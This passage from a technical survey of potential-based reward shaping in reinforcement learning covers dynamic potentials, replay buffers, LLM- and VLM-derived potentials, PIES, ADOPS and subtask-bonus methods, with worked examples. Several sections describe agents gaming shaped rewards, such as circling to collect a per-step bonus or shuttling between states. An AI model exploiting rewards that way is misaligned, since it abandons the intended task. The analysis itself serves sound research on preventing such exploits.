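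### Revising the potential during training

Experts may want to correct a potential Φ after watching the agent, and some methods update Φ automatically while the agent learns. *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (2021) suggests using a value function that can be learned faster than the agent's own. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current value estimates as the potential.

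In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012), Devlin and Kudenko proved that such changes are harmless if the shaping term is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ),

where Φₜ is the version of the potential in force when the agent arrives in sₜ. The departure term uses the old version and the arrival term uses the new one. For a three-step episode that ends in a terminal state, the shaping return is

(γΦ₁(s₁) − Φ₀(s₀)) + γ(γΦ₂(s₂) − Φ₁(s₁)) + γ²(0 − Φ₂(s₂)) = −Φ₀(s₀).

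The terms cancel as they do for a fixed potential, because the arrival and departure terms for each state use the same version.

Suppose the corridor's potentials are 0, 1 and 2, and the expert raises the last one to 3 before the agent gets to cell 2. On the straight run, the agent now receives shaping rewards of 0.9, 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 and −3. Discounted to the start, these are 0.9, 1.53 and −2.43, which add up to 0, as they did with fixed potentials.

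If the expert raises the potential of cell 2 from 2 to 3 while the agent is in that cell, the program must still subtract 2 when the agent leaves, because the reward on arrival used a potential of 2. Subtracting 3 would give the straight run a shaping return of −0.81 and cancel its whole task return. The program can avoid this by computing the potential once on arrival, saving it, and subtracting the saved value on departure.

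Devlin and Kudenko used random potentials that never stabilise to show that an agent can settle even when its potential doesn't, contrary to what some researchers had believed. They also proved that, unlike a fixed potential, a changing one isn't equivalent to a choice of starting values, because values set before training can't reflect later changes to the potential. A designer can therefore use a changing potential to keep influencing how the agent explores.

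Bahrpeyma is more cautious about potentials that depend on the learner itself, such as its current value estimates. The shaping terms still telescope along each episode. But the shaped reward for a transition now depends on the learner's parameters as well as the state, so the decision process is no longer fixed and the standard results about learning algorithms don't apply. With a neural network, each change in the potential also shifts the network's training target.

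### Stored experience

Many algorithms keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. If the potential changes after a transition enters the buffer, the designer has to choose which version of the potential to use for that transition.

Recomputing only one of the two terms is the harmful choice. A program could do this by accident if it saved the departure potential with each transition but recalculated the arrival potential. Suppose the corridor's potentials double from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 2 and 4, and the program updates only the arrival terms. A step from cell 1 to cell 2 now earns 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6, and the step back earns −0.2. The shaped return is 3.33 for the straight run and about 13.3 for shuttling forever, so the error rewards shuttling more than finishing, as the progress bonus did. The saved and new potentials of a state no longer cancel, so each time the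 agent visits a state it gains the amount by which that state's potential has risen since it was saved.

Recomputing both terms with the current potential avoids this. Bahrpeyma notes that the original theorem for a fixed potential then applies to the stored data until the next revision, when the program has to recompute both terms. The agent faces a sequence of learning problems with the same optimal policies, although the changing rewards may still slow its learning.

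Leaving the old rewards unchanged can misrank actions, even though the two terms then match along each recorded episode, because a replay buffer mixes transitions from different times. Suppose a state has two exits, worth 1 and 0.8. The agent tried the worse exit when the state's potential was 0.1 and the better one after the potential had risen to 0.5. The stored rewards are 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the worse exit looks better. Devlin and Kudenko expect such reversals to be temporary for a single agent that keeps exploring, but a replay buffer keeps the old rewards in use for longer. Recomputing both terms is safer, but the program must then store the task reward separately from the shaping reward.

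### Potentials from a vision-language model

Müller and Kudenko replace the human expert with a vision-language model, a model that takes images and text as input. The designer supplies a one-sentence goal such as "Open a drawer". Every 4,000 training steps, the program shows the model 20 pairs of images from the agent's experience and asks which image in each pair is closer to the goal. A second, smaller network learns a score r(s) that predicts these preferences, and the potential is

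Φ(s) = 0.9 × sigmoid(r(s)),

or zero if s is terminal. The sigmoid function squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. After each update, the program recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer.

The researchers tested the method on simulated robot arms in two benchmarks, Meta-World and Franka Kitchen, with five training runs per task, and measured the agents by the task reward. Agents trained with the method learned faster on every task than agents given only the sparse reward, though only slightly faster on two. For comparison, the researchers also added the same kind of learned score directly to the task reward, without turning it into a potential. This helped on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others.

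The model's preferences between images were often wrong. Its accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 75.3%, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same image. In Meta-World, the model chose whichever image came second in at least 80% of its answers. On the button-pressing task, its preferences were only 59.4% accurate, but the agent still learned faster with them than with a human-designed dense reward.

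Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave correct preferences except for errors at a chosen rate, to separate the effect of accuracy from the model's peculiarities. Over 20 runs on a door-opening task, agents learned more efficiently once accuracy reached 60%. They learned the task even when every preference was wrong.

Müller and Kudenko rely on the earlier theorems for policy invariance. The experiments are consistent with it, since even near-random preferences didn't push returns below those of the sparse reward. But the experiments can't confirm that the set of optimal policies is unchanged, because no one computed that set for these tasks.

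### Potentials from a language model's scores

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) give a language model a text description of the starting state and have it break the task into subgoals. The model then rates the agent's progress towards the current subgoal g from 0 to 1, and the potential Φ(s, g) is that rating times a constant. They present a proof that the optimal policies stay the same however wrong the ratings are.

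The proof has a gap because their shaping term, γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), uses the old subgoal in both potentials even when the agent has just completed it. Suppose the agent picks up a key, which earns a rating of 1 for that subgoal, and its rating for the next subgoal, opening the door, is 0.2. With the constant set to 1, the agent gains γ × 1 on arrival, but the next step subtracts only 0.2, so the agent keeps the difference. Their algorithm also replans periodically and after failures, which gives the agent more chances to gain extra reward this way. Using the new subgoal in the arrival term, as in the taxi example, would close the gap, provided the terminal potential is also zero.

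Their numerical check doesn't reveal the problem. It covers a task with three states and no change of subgoal, where all four potentials tested preserved the optimal policy. One of these was 1 in every state, and the shaped value they report for it, 0.71, is only possible if the terminal state also had a potential of 1. Under the terminal rule, the value would be −0.1. Breaking the rule didn't change the optimal policy in this task, but it can in others.

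Hounwanou and colleagues don't claim that the method speeds up learning. They tested the planner by itself on 20 MiniGrid tasks, where its plans covered 54.8% of the subgoals in hand-written solutions and contained an average of 5.3 subgoals that matched none of the hand-written ones. In a small training run on DoorKey, the program that checks whether a subgoal is complete didn't recognise the wording of the model's plans.

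### Statistics over groups of attempts

A language-model agent that shops on a website or handles objects in a text-based house may take dozens of actions before it is told whether it succeeded. Training methods often run the agent on the same task several times and compare the results. When an attempt fails, these methods tend to penalize every action in it, including the good ones.

*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates a potential from the attempts themselves. When several attempts reach the same observation, its potential Φ is the average discounted outcome over all those visits. Ignoring discounting, suppose four attempts reach a closed cabinet and one of them succeeds, so the closed cabinet has Φ = 0.25. Two of the four open the cabinet, including the successful one, so the open cabinet has Φ = 0.5. The attempt that opened the cabinet but later failed still gets +0.25 for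 opening it.

This estimate resembles the ideal potential, but it approximates the value under the agent's current policy, not V*. The program then rescales the potential differences within each group of identical observations, gives them less weight on tasks that the agent usually solves, and adds them to the signal that determines how strongly to reinforce each action. Zheng and colleagues state that this isn't a policy-invariant reward transformation. The rescaling alone breaks the cancellation, because it multiplies the differences at different states by different amounts.

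They trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The closest competitors were GiGPO and HGPO, two earlier methods that also compare individual steps. The table gives success rates in percent for the smaller and the larger model.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
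|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 90.2 / 93.3 | 84.8 / 92.2 | 66.5 / 77.6 |
| HGPO | 92.8 / 95.4 | 90.2 / 92.1 | 71.5 / 78.5 |
| PGPO | 93.0 / 96.5 | 88.7 / 90.8 | 75.0 / 79.1 |

PGPO leads on familiar tasks and shopping tasks but not on unfamiliar tasks, and several of its leads are about a point or less. Its performance depends heavily on how the potential is weighted. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, the smaller model reached 89.7% without the potential, 87.6% with it at full weight, and 93.0% when its weight was reduced on easier tasks.

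### Bonuses that are not potentials

A language model can also write the reward program directly. Wang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to do this for nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated-robot tasks. They did not require the rewards to be potential-based, and they state that the rewards are not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

On the larger version of DoorKey, one generated program gave +0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect it and succeeded about 5% of the time. With the discount factor of 0.99, walking forward indefinitely yields a discounted return of up to 0.02/0.01 = 2, so the bonus can outweigh a goal reward of 1.

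Other generated rewards worked well, but results varied widely. On the same task, agents' success rate rose from 2.3% without shaping to 58.3% with a reward that the model wrote in one attempt, though the standard deviation across runs was 47 percentage points. On LavaGap, where the agent must cross a strip of lava, the generated rewards lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%.

Wang and colleagues then warned the model about common mistakes and let it revise its program after short trial runs. Revision can repair a harmful bonus if someone notices it in a trial run. The warnings and revisions together raised success on the larger DoorKey to 97.6%, but LavaGap reached only 54.4%, still below training without shaping. When they gave the one-attempt and revised versions the same initial instructions and compared them across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences remained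 statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

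## Can any reward an expert writes be made policy-invariant?

Experts and language models often write rewards for actions rather than states. For example, a driving instructor is more likely to tell a learner where to brake than to rate each stretch of road. A designer can turn this advice into a reward each time the agent brakes there, but such a reward usually isn't potential-based, so it may change the optimal policy. Several methods accept these rewards and are meant to preserve the original optimal policy. The ones that succeed need a different way of choosing actions, a point in training after which the advice no longer counts, or accurate estimates of how good each action is, none of which an ordinary potential requires.

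### Potentials that depend on the action

In *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. Their look-ahead advice has the form

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. An expert can give braking near a crossing a potential of 1 and every other action there a potential of 0.

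The shaping return telescopes as before, but it leaves −Φ(s, a) instead of −Φ(s). Each action's value falls by that action's own potential, so a different action can look best. Suppose the expert advises the agent in the corridor to go right and gives that action a potential of 1 in every cell.

| Cell | Action | Value under the task reward | Potential | Value under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
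| 0 | Right | 0.81 | 1 | −0.19 |
| 0 | Left | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 1 | Right | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | Left | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | Right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Left | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

An agent that picks the action with the highest shaped value goes left in every cell, the opposite of the advice. The agent has to add the potential back and pick the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q′ is the value learned from the shaped reward. If the estimates are accurate, this sum is the action's value under the task reward.

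Adding the potential back also makes the advice useful. Before training, every Q′ is zero, so the agent chooses by the potential alone and follows the expert. As the agent learns, Q′ comes to include −Φ, which cancels the added potential, so the advice stops affecting the choice. An agent whose network outputs action probabilities directly has no action values to correct, so the method doesn't work for it without changes.

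Look-back advice avoids the correction by using the previous action instead of the next one:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous state, previous action) / γ.

When the agent takes an action, it receives that action's potential, which is then subtracted one step later. From any step onwards, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(previous state, previous action) / γ. The agent can no longer change this amount, so it can choose by Q′ alone. As with terminal states, the designer must give an episode's final action a potential of zero. The rewards are also noisier, since the same action in the same state earns different amounts depending on the agent's previous step. Wiewiora and colleagues provided the theory only for the look-ahead form.

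### Learning a potential from the expert's reward

Action potentials still don't let the expert choose the shaping reward the agent receives. If braking has a potential of 1 in two neighbouring states and there is no discounting, an agent that brakes in both gets a shaping reward of 1 − 1 = 0 for braking in the first. The expert can't plan around this without knowing which states lead to which. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) use this example to argue that the expert should specify the shaping reward directly and let the program find a potential that produces it.

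Their method is called dynamic potential-based advice. The agent keeps its usual table of action values, Q, and the program adds an advice table, Φ, which starts at zero. At each step:

1. The agent takes action a in state s, arrives in s′, and uses Q to choose its next action a′.
2. The program moves Φ(s, a) part of the way towards −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′), where R† is the reward the expert wrote.
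3. The program adds γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) to the task reward, taking the arrival term from the updated advice table and the departure term from the old one.
4. The program updates Q with the resulting shaped reward.

The minus sign in front of R† makes the conversion work. Once the advice table has settled,

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γ × the average of Φ(s′, a′),

so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) is equal to R†(s, a) on average. On a single transition it also includes some noise, because the next state and action may have a higher or lower potential than the average.

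In the corridor, suppose R† is the progress bonus of 1 for going right and the agent goes straight to the goal. The advice table settles at −2.71, −1.9 and −1 for going right from cells 0, 1 and 2. The shaping reward for the first step is then 0.9 × (−1.9) + 2.71 = 1, and the other two steps also get 1, so the learned potential reproduces the expert's bonus.

Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that this preserves the optimal policy and that the agent needs no correction when it chooses actions, because the advice table starts at zero. The advice table must learn faster than Q to settle, and it roughly doubles the bookkeeping.

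### The experiments of 2015

Their first test was a 20 × 20 grid with a reward only at the goal in the far corner. The expert's reward was 1 for every move right or down, which recreates the bicycle problem. An agent that pushes against the right-hand wall forever collects up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in discounted bonuses, while one that takes the direct route collects just over 30. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes, agents that received the bonus directly got worse at reaching the goal as training went on. Agents that received the converted bonus learned much faster than agents without advice.

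The second test was cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 10,000 steps. The expert's reward was 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leans. The table gives the average number of steps the agents balanced the pole in the last tenth of training, first with the best discount factor for each method and then with 0.8 for every method.

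| Shaping | Best discount factor | Steps with the best factor | Steps with 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Expert's reward added directly | 0.99 | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Expert's reward used as an action potential | 0.99 | 8,618 | 80 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 0.99 | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Converted expert's reward | 0.4 | 9,982 | 8,662 |

The conversion performed better in both columns. But at a discount factor of 0.4, a fall ten steps away counts for about a ten-thousandth of an immediate one, so the agent learned mostly from the expert's rule. Adding the reward directly also worked well here, because the aim is to keep the episode going and a loop that collects bonuses forever does no harm. Adding it directly can still make some optimal policies suboptimal. For example, an agent that holds the pole perfectly upright does the task as well as possible but never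 earns the bonus.

Harutyunyan and colleagues used helpful advice in both tests. Misleading advice would be a better test of policy invariance, but they didn't try it.

### Where the guarantee fails

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that the claim of invariance is false. Harutyunyan is one of the co-authors. The error is in which version of the potential remains after the telescoping. The 2015 proof subtracts Φ₀(s, a), the starting value in the advice table, from the value of every action. That is correct only for the first action of the agent's training. An agent that takes action a in state s at a later time t has

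Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a),

where Φₜ is the advice table at that time. By then the table contains different values for different actions, so starting it at zero doesn't help. Devlin and Kudenko's result on changing potentials survives because their potential depends only on the state.

The way the conversion works leads to the same conclusion. Once the advice table has settled, it holds the negative of the expected return from the expert's reward, so Q′ is the task value plus that return. An agent that chooses by Q′ therefore maximises the same total as one that receives the expert's reward directly. A conversion that faithfully reproduces the expert's reward also reproduces its effect on the optimal policy. In the 20 × 20 grid, the agents may have learned the route before the advice table settled, which would explain why the bonus didn't trap them.

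Behboudian and colleagues tested the claim on a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount factor of 0.3, and a bad expert who gives a reward of 1 for moving away from the goal. In a cell next to the goal, finishing immediately is worth 1. An agent that steps back, returns and then finishes gets 1 + 0.3² × 1 = 1.09, so stepping back is better when the expert's reward is included. Over 50 runs, agents trained with the conversion didn't settle on the optimal policy, and more exploration at the start of training didn't help.

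The correction, which look-ahead advice also needs, is to have the agent pick the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a). With it, agents in the small grid reached the optimal policy despite the bad advice. But when the expert instead rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice.

The slowdown comes from a lag between the two tables. Following good advice earns positive rewards, so the advice table, Φ, becomes increasingly negative for the recommended actions. Suppose Φ for a recommended action was −0.2 when the agent last learned from it, which raised Q′ by 0.2, and has since fallen to −0.5. The corrected score is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, while an action the expert never mentioned still scores 0. The agent avoids the recommended action until Q′ catches up with Φ.

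Even without the lag, the advice would help little after the correction. Look-ahead advice with a fixed potential helps because the agent starts with a preference for the recommended actions. The advice table starts at zero, so it gives the agent no initial preference, and once both tables are accurate, the corrected scores equal the task values.

### Keeping the advice out of the reward

As a replacement, Behboudian and colleagues proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. The agent learns Q from the task reward alone, while the program learns the same advice table as before. The advice enters only when the agent chooses an action. Apart from occasional random exploration, it picks the action with the highest

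Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

where ξ is the weight of the advice. Since −Φ is the expected return from the expert's reward, this favours actions that lead to a lot of recommended behaviour later on, as well as actions that the expert recommends now. TAMER, an earlier method by Knox and Stone, fits a model to a person's feedback, and some versions use only the predicted immediate feedback to bias the agent's choice.

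The weight ξ is 1 in the first episode and falls by 1/C after each one until it reaches 0. With C = 50, it is 0.5 after 25 episodes and 0 after 50. In the small grid, suppose the agent estimates that finishing is worth 1 in task reward and nothing in expert reward, while stepping back is worth 0.09 in task reward and 1 in expert reward. At ξ = 1, stepping back scores 1.09 and finishing scores 1. Once ξ drops below 0.91, finishing scores higher.

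After the advice has faded, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner, and the standard convergence result for Sarsa applies. This guarantee is weaker than that of a potential, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged throughout training. PIES guarantees only that the agent will reach an optimal policy if it keeps exploring for long enough after the fade. Switching the advice off early doesn't fully remove its influence, because Sarsa estimates the value of the policy the agent has been following, including the choices that the advice influenced.

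In the small grid, PIES found the optimal policy when the expert was bad and learned slightly faster than unadvised agents when the expert was good. In the 20 × 20 grid and a version of cart-pole capped at 200 steps, it learned faster than both the unadvised agents and the corrected conversion. The researchers used only good advice in these two larger tasks. They tuned the learning rates and C for the best learning curves, and the best C depended on the advice.

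| Task | Advice | Best C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 grid | Bad | 5 |
| 2 × 2 grid | Good | 50 |
| 20 × 20 grid | Good | 100 |
| Cart-pole | Good | 200 |

A designer who doesn't know whether the expert's advice is good can't choose C this way. Fading the advice out slowly wastes training time if it is bad, and fading it out quickly loses its benefit if it is good.

### Correcting only the rewards that change the choice

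Fading the advice to zero is safe, but some tasks may need it throughout training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADOPS, a method that keeps the extra reward for as long as the designer likes and changes it only where it would otherwise alter which actions are optimal.

They start from the observation that the shaping return doesn't have to be the same whatever the agent does. To preserve the optimal policies in a given environment, two weaker conditions are enough:

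- Actions that tie for best under the task reward must still tie when the shaping return is included.
- Every other action must still be worse than these.

For example, a shaping term that gives the agent a second copy of the task reward meets both conditions, yet Forbes and colleagues prove that no potential-based term can produce it. This is compatible with the necessity half of the 1999 theorem because ADOPS relies on knowledge of the environment in the form of estimated values.

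The program estimates task returns and shaping returns separately. Let V_E(s) and Q_E(s, a) be the state value and action value when only the task reward counts, and let V_I(s) be the state value when only the shaping reward counts. If the extra reward for a transition is F, the program adds a correction F₂. For an action that is worse than the policy's own behaviour under the task reward, so that Q_E < V_E, the correction is

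F₂ = min(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F − ε),

where ε is a tiny positive number. For any other action, it is

F₂ = max(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F).

The quantity F + γV_I(s′) is the shaping return from taking the action. The first formula lowers this return if it would otherwise make up for the action's shortfall in task reward. The second raises the return if it would otherwise make a good action look worse than it is.

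Forbes and colleagues first state an ideal version that uses the values of an optimal policy. In this version, V_I is the highest shaping return that any optimal policy can collect. Suppose an agent has three exits, each of which ends the episode. If the highest bonus for an optimal exit is 0.1, then V_I = 0.1.

| Exit | Task reward | Original bonus | Corrected bonus | Total after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
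| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 − ε | 1.1 − ε |

Without the correction, C would be best, with a total of 1.3. If its bonus had been 0.2, its total would have been 1.0, and the program would not have corrected it.

In the example, C is 0.2 worse than the other two exits under the task reward. A potential-based term would keep that gap, but here it shrinks to ε, which Forbes and colleagues set to 0.0000001 in their experiments. An agent with noisy estimates can't detect a difference that small, so it may keep choosing C even though C isn't optimal.

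### What ADOPS assumes

An agent in training doesn't know the optimal values, so the practical version uses the values of its current policy. The proof assumes that these values are exact and that training ends only at what Forbes and colleagues call a stable policy. Roughly, a policy is stable if changing its action in a single state never gives a policy that looks at least as good before the switch and strictly better after it.

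The stability assumption is necessary because the correction may produce only a tie. Suppose an agent always takes an exit worth 0.8 plus a bonus of 0.5, while another exit is worth 1 with no bonus. Under the current policy, V_E is 0.8 and V_I is 0.5. The correction raises the bonus on the better exit to 0.3, so both exits total 1.3. The agent then has no incentive to switch to the better exit until it tries it. Forbes and colleagues argue that any competent learning algorithm explores enough to try it.

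In practice, a neural network estimates the values. The paper argues that training converges with the correction as it would without it, provided the estimation errors stay bounded. This claim is much less precise than the guarantee for a potential. If the network mistakes a bad action for a good one, the program applies the wrong formula and may raise the bonus when it should cut it. However, the method doesn't require episodes to end, and it accepts any extra reward, including one that depends on the agent's whole training history.

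### Results on Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent must make long sequences of moves before it scores. The extra reward was a novelty bonus rather than expert advice. This bonus, called random network distillation (RND), is larger for screens that the agent has rarely seen, and it is known to change the optimal policy. Agents trained with it in this game tend to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

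The usual set-up for this game clips every score to between −1 and 1. Forbes and colleagues divided the scores by 1,000 instead, because clipping makes 1,000 and 2,000 points look the same and can itself change the optimal policy. They compared the methods by the final agents' game scores, mostly with 20 runs each.

Most methods that preserve the optimal policy did worse than the uncorrected novelty bonus. The best versions of a method that takes bonuses back later in the episode scored significantly lower. PIES did well early on but declined as its weight approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered. Its final score was also lower than with the uncorrected bonus, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Forbes and colleagues added the bonus to the reward and faded it there, whereas the original PIES, by Behboudian and colleagues, kept the advice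 out of the reward. Still, the decline suggests that an agent in this game needs the bonus long after training starts.

All three versions of ADOPS scored significantly higher than PIES, and their average scores were also higher than the uncorrected bonus's. The best version phases in the correction from zero to full strength, because the value estimates are poor early in training. It was the only one Forbes and colleagues report as significantly better than the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence, because they compared many methods on a single game.

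The scores also can't be used to test invariance, because no one has computed the optimal policies for this game. An agent can score higher because the correction removes a harmful distraction or because it happens to weaken a bonus that was too large. PIES's strong start suggests the second explanation, and Forbes and colleagues found that a version of ADOPS with half the original bonus learned faster.

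### Guarantees and costs

The table compares the methods when the expert's advice is about actions.

| Method | What the proof covers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead advice | Unchanged optimal policy if the agent adds the potential back when it chooses | The expert has to give potentials, and the agent needs action values |
| Conversion of 2015 | No invariance, because the proof is wrong | An advice table |
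| Corrected conversion | Unchanged optimal policy if the agent adds back the current potential | An advice table, and slower learning with good advice in the one test |
| PIES | Convergence to an optimal policy after the advice has faded | An advice table, a fading schedule, and no help from the advice late in training |
| ADOPS | Unchanged optimal policies at the end of training, with exact values and a stable policy | Separate value estimates for the task and the bonus, and possibly tiny gaps between good and bad actions |

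An expert's reward can therefore be arbitrary, but unlike the theorem for fixed potentials, the guarantee then depends on how the agent learns as well as on the reward. Three of the methods also change the guidance while the agent is learning from it, and Bahrpeyma lists as unresolved how the speed at which a shaping signal adapts relates to the learner's stability.

For many action rules, the expert can avoid these drawbacks by describing the states the actions lead to. In the 20 × 20 grid, "go right or down" is nearly the same advice as a potential of x + y, where x and y are the agent's coordinates. Harutyunyan and colleagues left this potential out of their comparison because it uses knowledge about states instead of actions, but they remark that it performs better than their conversion early in training because the agent doesn't have to learn the potential. The rule to brake near a crossing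 becomes a potential that decreases as the car's speed increases when the crossing is close.

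## Can a reward for a whole trajectory preserve the optimal policy?

A reward for a whole trajectory can preserve the optimal policy, but a simple bonus at the end of a good episode usually doesn't. Suppose a car can take two routes. Route X has a task return of 1.0 and includes one hard brake, and route Y has a task return of 0.8 and includes none. A designer who wants smoother driving adds a bonus b at the end of any trip without a hard brake. Ignoring discounting, this raises Y's return to 0.8 + b and leaves X's at 1.0. Y becomes optimal if b is above 0.2, and the routes tie if b is exactly 0.2, which also changes the set of optimal policies.

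A smaller bonus would be harmless on this map, but to guarantee that shaping is harmless on every map, the designer has to control the shaping term's total over a whole trajectory.

### Equal shaping returns

If every trajectory from a starting state s₀ has the same shaping return, c(s₀), then shaping adds c(s₀) to every policy's expected return from s₀, and the order of the policies doesn't change. The individual shaping rewards can depend on anything that has happened in the episode. Potential-based shaping is the special case in which their sum telescopes to −Φ(s₀).

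A term that meets this condition changes when the agent receives feedback without favouring any trajectory over another. In the route example, the designer could subtract b from the reward at the agent's first hard brake and add b back at the end of the trip. The shaping return is then −b + b = 0 on X and 0 on Y. The immediate penalty may steer the agent towards gentler driving early in training, but X is still the optimal route. A designer who wants the trained agent to take Y has to include smoothness in the task reward.

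The condition also has to hold for an agent partway through an episode. After a hard brake on route X, the agent will still get its refund whatever it does next, so the refund doesn't affect its remaining choices.

Equal shaping returns are sufficient but not necessary to preserve the optimal policy, as ADOPS showed. The next method also does not require equal returns and relies on a small bonus instead.

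### Paying for subtasks and withdrawing the payment

*ELLA* describes a method for agents that follow written instructions, such as "put the red ball next to the blue box", in grid worlds called BabyAI. The agent gets a task reward only when it completes the whole instruction. An expert supplies a list of simpler instructions, or subtasks, such as "go to the red ball", and a program or a person supplies examples of states in which each one is complete. A classifier learns from these examples to detect completed subtasks. During training, another classifier learns which subtasks tend to accompany success at the full instruction.

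The agent receives a bonus λ the first time in an episode that it completes a relevant subtask, with at most one bonus per step. If it fails at the full instruction, it keeps its bonuses. If it succeeds at step N, the program subtracts

Σ γ^(t−N) λ

from the final reward, where the sum runs over the steps t at which the agent received a bonus. The factor γ^(t−N) is greater than 1 and acts like interest. With γ = 0.99, an agent that received λ at step 10 and succeeds at step 30 has to repay about 1.22λ, which is worth exactly as much as the original bonus after discounting.

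A successful trajectory therefore has a shaping return of zero, while a failed one can have a positive shaping return. The researchers considered withdrawing the bonuses after failures too, which would have made all shaping returns equal. They decided against it because a failing agent would then score zero no matter how many subtasks it completed, and might learn more slowly.

Since failing agents keep their bonuses, λ has to be small enough that no failure outscores an optimal success. The researchers require

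λ < γ^H r_H / K,

where H is the maximum number of steps, r_H is the task reward for succeeding at the very last step, and K is the number of simple instructions. The most a failing agent can collect is Kλ, and the least a success can be worth is γ^H r_H.

In one of their single-room tasks, H is 128, K is 36 and γ is 0.99. The task reward falls from nearly 20 for succeeding immediately to 2 for succeeding at the last step. The formula then limits λ to about 0.015. A designer who knows the task better can use a larger bonus. For example, the limit would be about 1.9 if an optimal agent always finished within 40 steps and no episode had more than five subtasks.

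### A gap in the argument for the bound

The proof sketch in *ELLA* compares one successful trajectory with one failed trajectory. This is enough when the agent knows the outcome of each choice, but a policy may succeed only some of the time. Suppose a success is worth 1 and all the bonuses together are worth 0.5, so the bound holds.

| Policy | Chance of success | Bonuses after a failure | Task return | Shaped return |
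|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 40% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The shaped reward favours B, which succeeds less often. In BabyAI the agent sees only part of a randomly arranged room, so uncertain outcomes are plausible. A designer can avoid the problem by withdrawing the bonuses after failures too, but this removes the guidance that the researchers wanted to keep.

### What subtask bonuses did in BabyAI

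The researchers tested the method on six groups of BabyAI tasks, with three training runs per method in each group. They compared it with unshaped training and LEARN, an earlier method that rewards an agent when the frequencies of its actions seem to match the instruction.

The bonuses helped most when the subtasks covered the hard part of the instruction. For example, to open a locked door, the agent first has to pick up a key of the right colour, which random exploration rarely achieves. Agents learned this task faster with a bonus for picking up relevant keys. Bonuses for reaching objects gave no gain in a group of tasks where the agent mainly had to reach an object. The gain was marginal in a group with more than 1.5 million possible instructions, because agents rarely saw the same instruction twice and the relevance classifier had little to learn from.

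Cutting the number of the expert's examples used to train the completion detector from 15,000 to 2,000 did not affect the agents' performance. The agents did worse with 500 examples. With 100, the detector was only 66% accurate, and the bonuses were too noisy to learn from.

*EAGER* (Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2022) replaces the expert's list of subtasks with questions about the instruction. A program creates each question by hiding one noun or adjective, so "Put the red ball next to the blue box" gives four questions. A model then predicts the missing word from the trajectory so far. The first time the model answers a question correctly, the agent receives a bonus of λ times the model's confidence. If the agent succeeds, the program withdraws these bonuses, as in *ELLA*. The upper limit on λ is inversely proportional to the number of questions, so with four questions instead of 36 subtasks,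 λ can be nine times as large on the same task.

On most tasks, over four runs each, agents trained this way learned about as fast as agents with subtask bonuses, or faster. The question-answering model needed 7,500 example trajectories per task, which a scripted bot supplied, but no expert had to choose the subtasks. Carta and colleagues rely on the proof in *ELLA* for policy invariance, so their guarantee has the same gap.

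### Taking back a bonus in every episode

In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) take the bonuses back whether or not the agent succeeds. They designed their method for intrinsic motivation, which means bonuses for behaviour such as exploring new states. These bonuses depend on the agent's history, because a state is new only on the first visit. The method also works for an expert's bonus that depends on earlier events in a trip.

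Let F₀, F₁, … be the original bonuses in an episode of N steps. The method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), pays each bonus as usual until the last step. There it replaces the bonus with

−Σ γ^(n+1−N) Fₙ, summed from n = 0 to N − 2.

Discounted to the start of the episode, this equals minus the sum of all earlier bonuses, so the shaping return is zero.

The name comes from the way Forbes and colleagues derive the formula. Let Uₜ be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t onwards. Then

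Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁,

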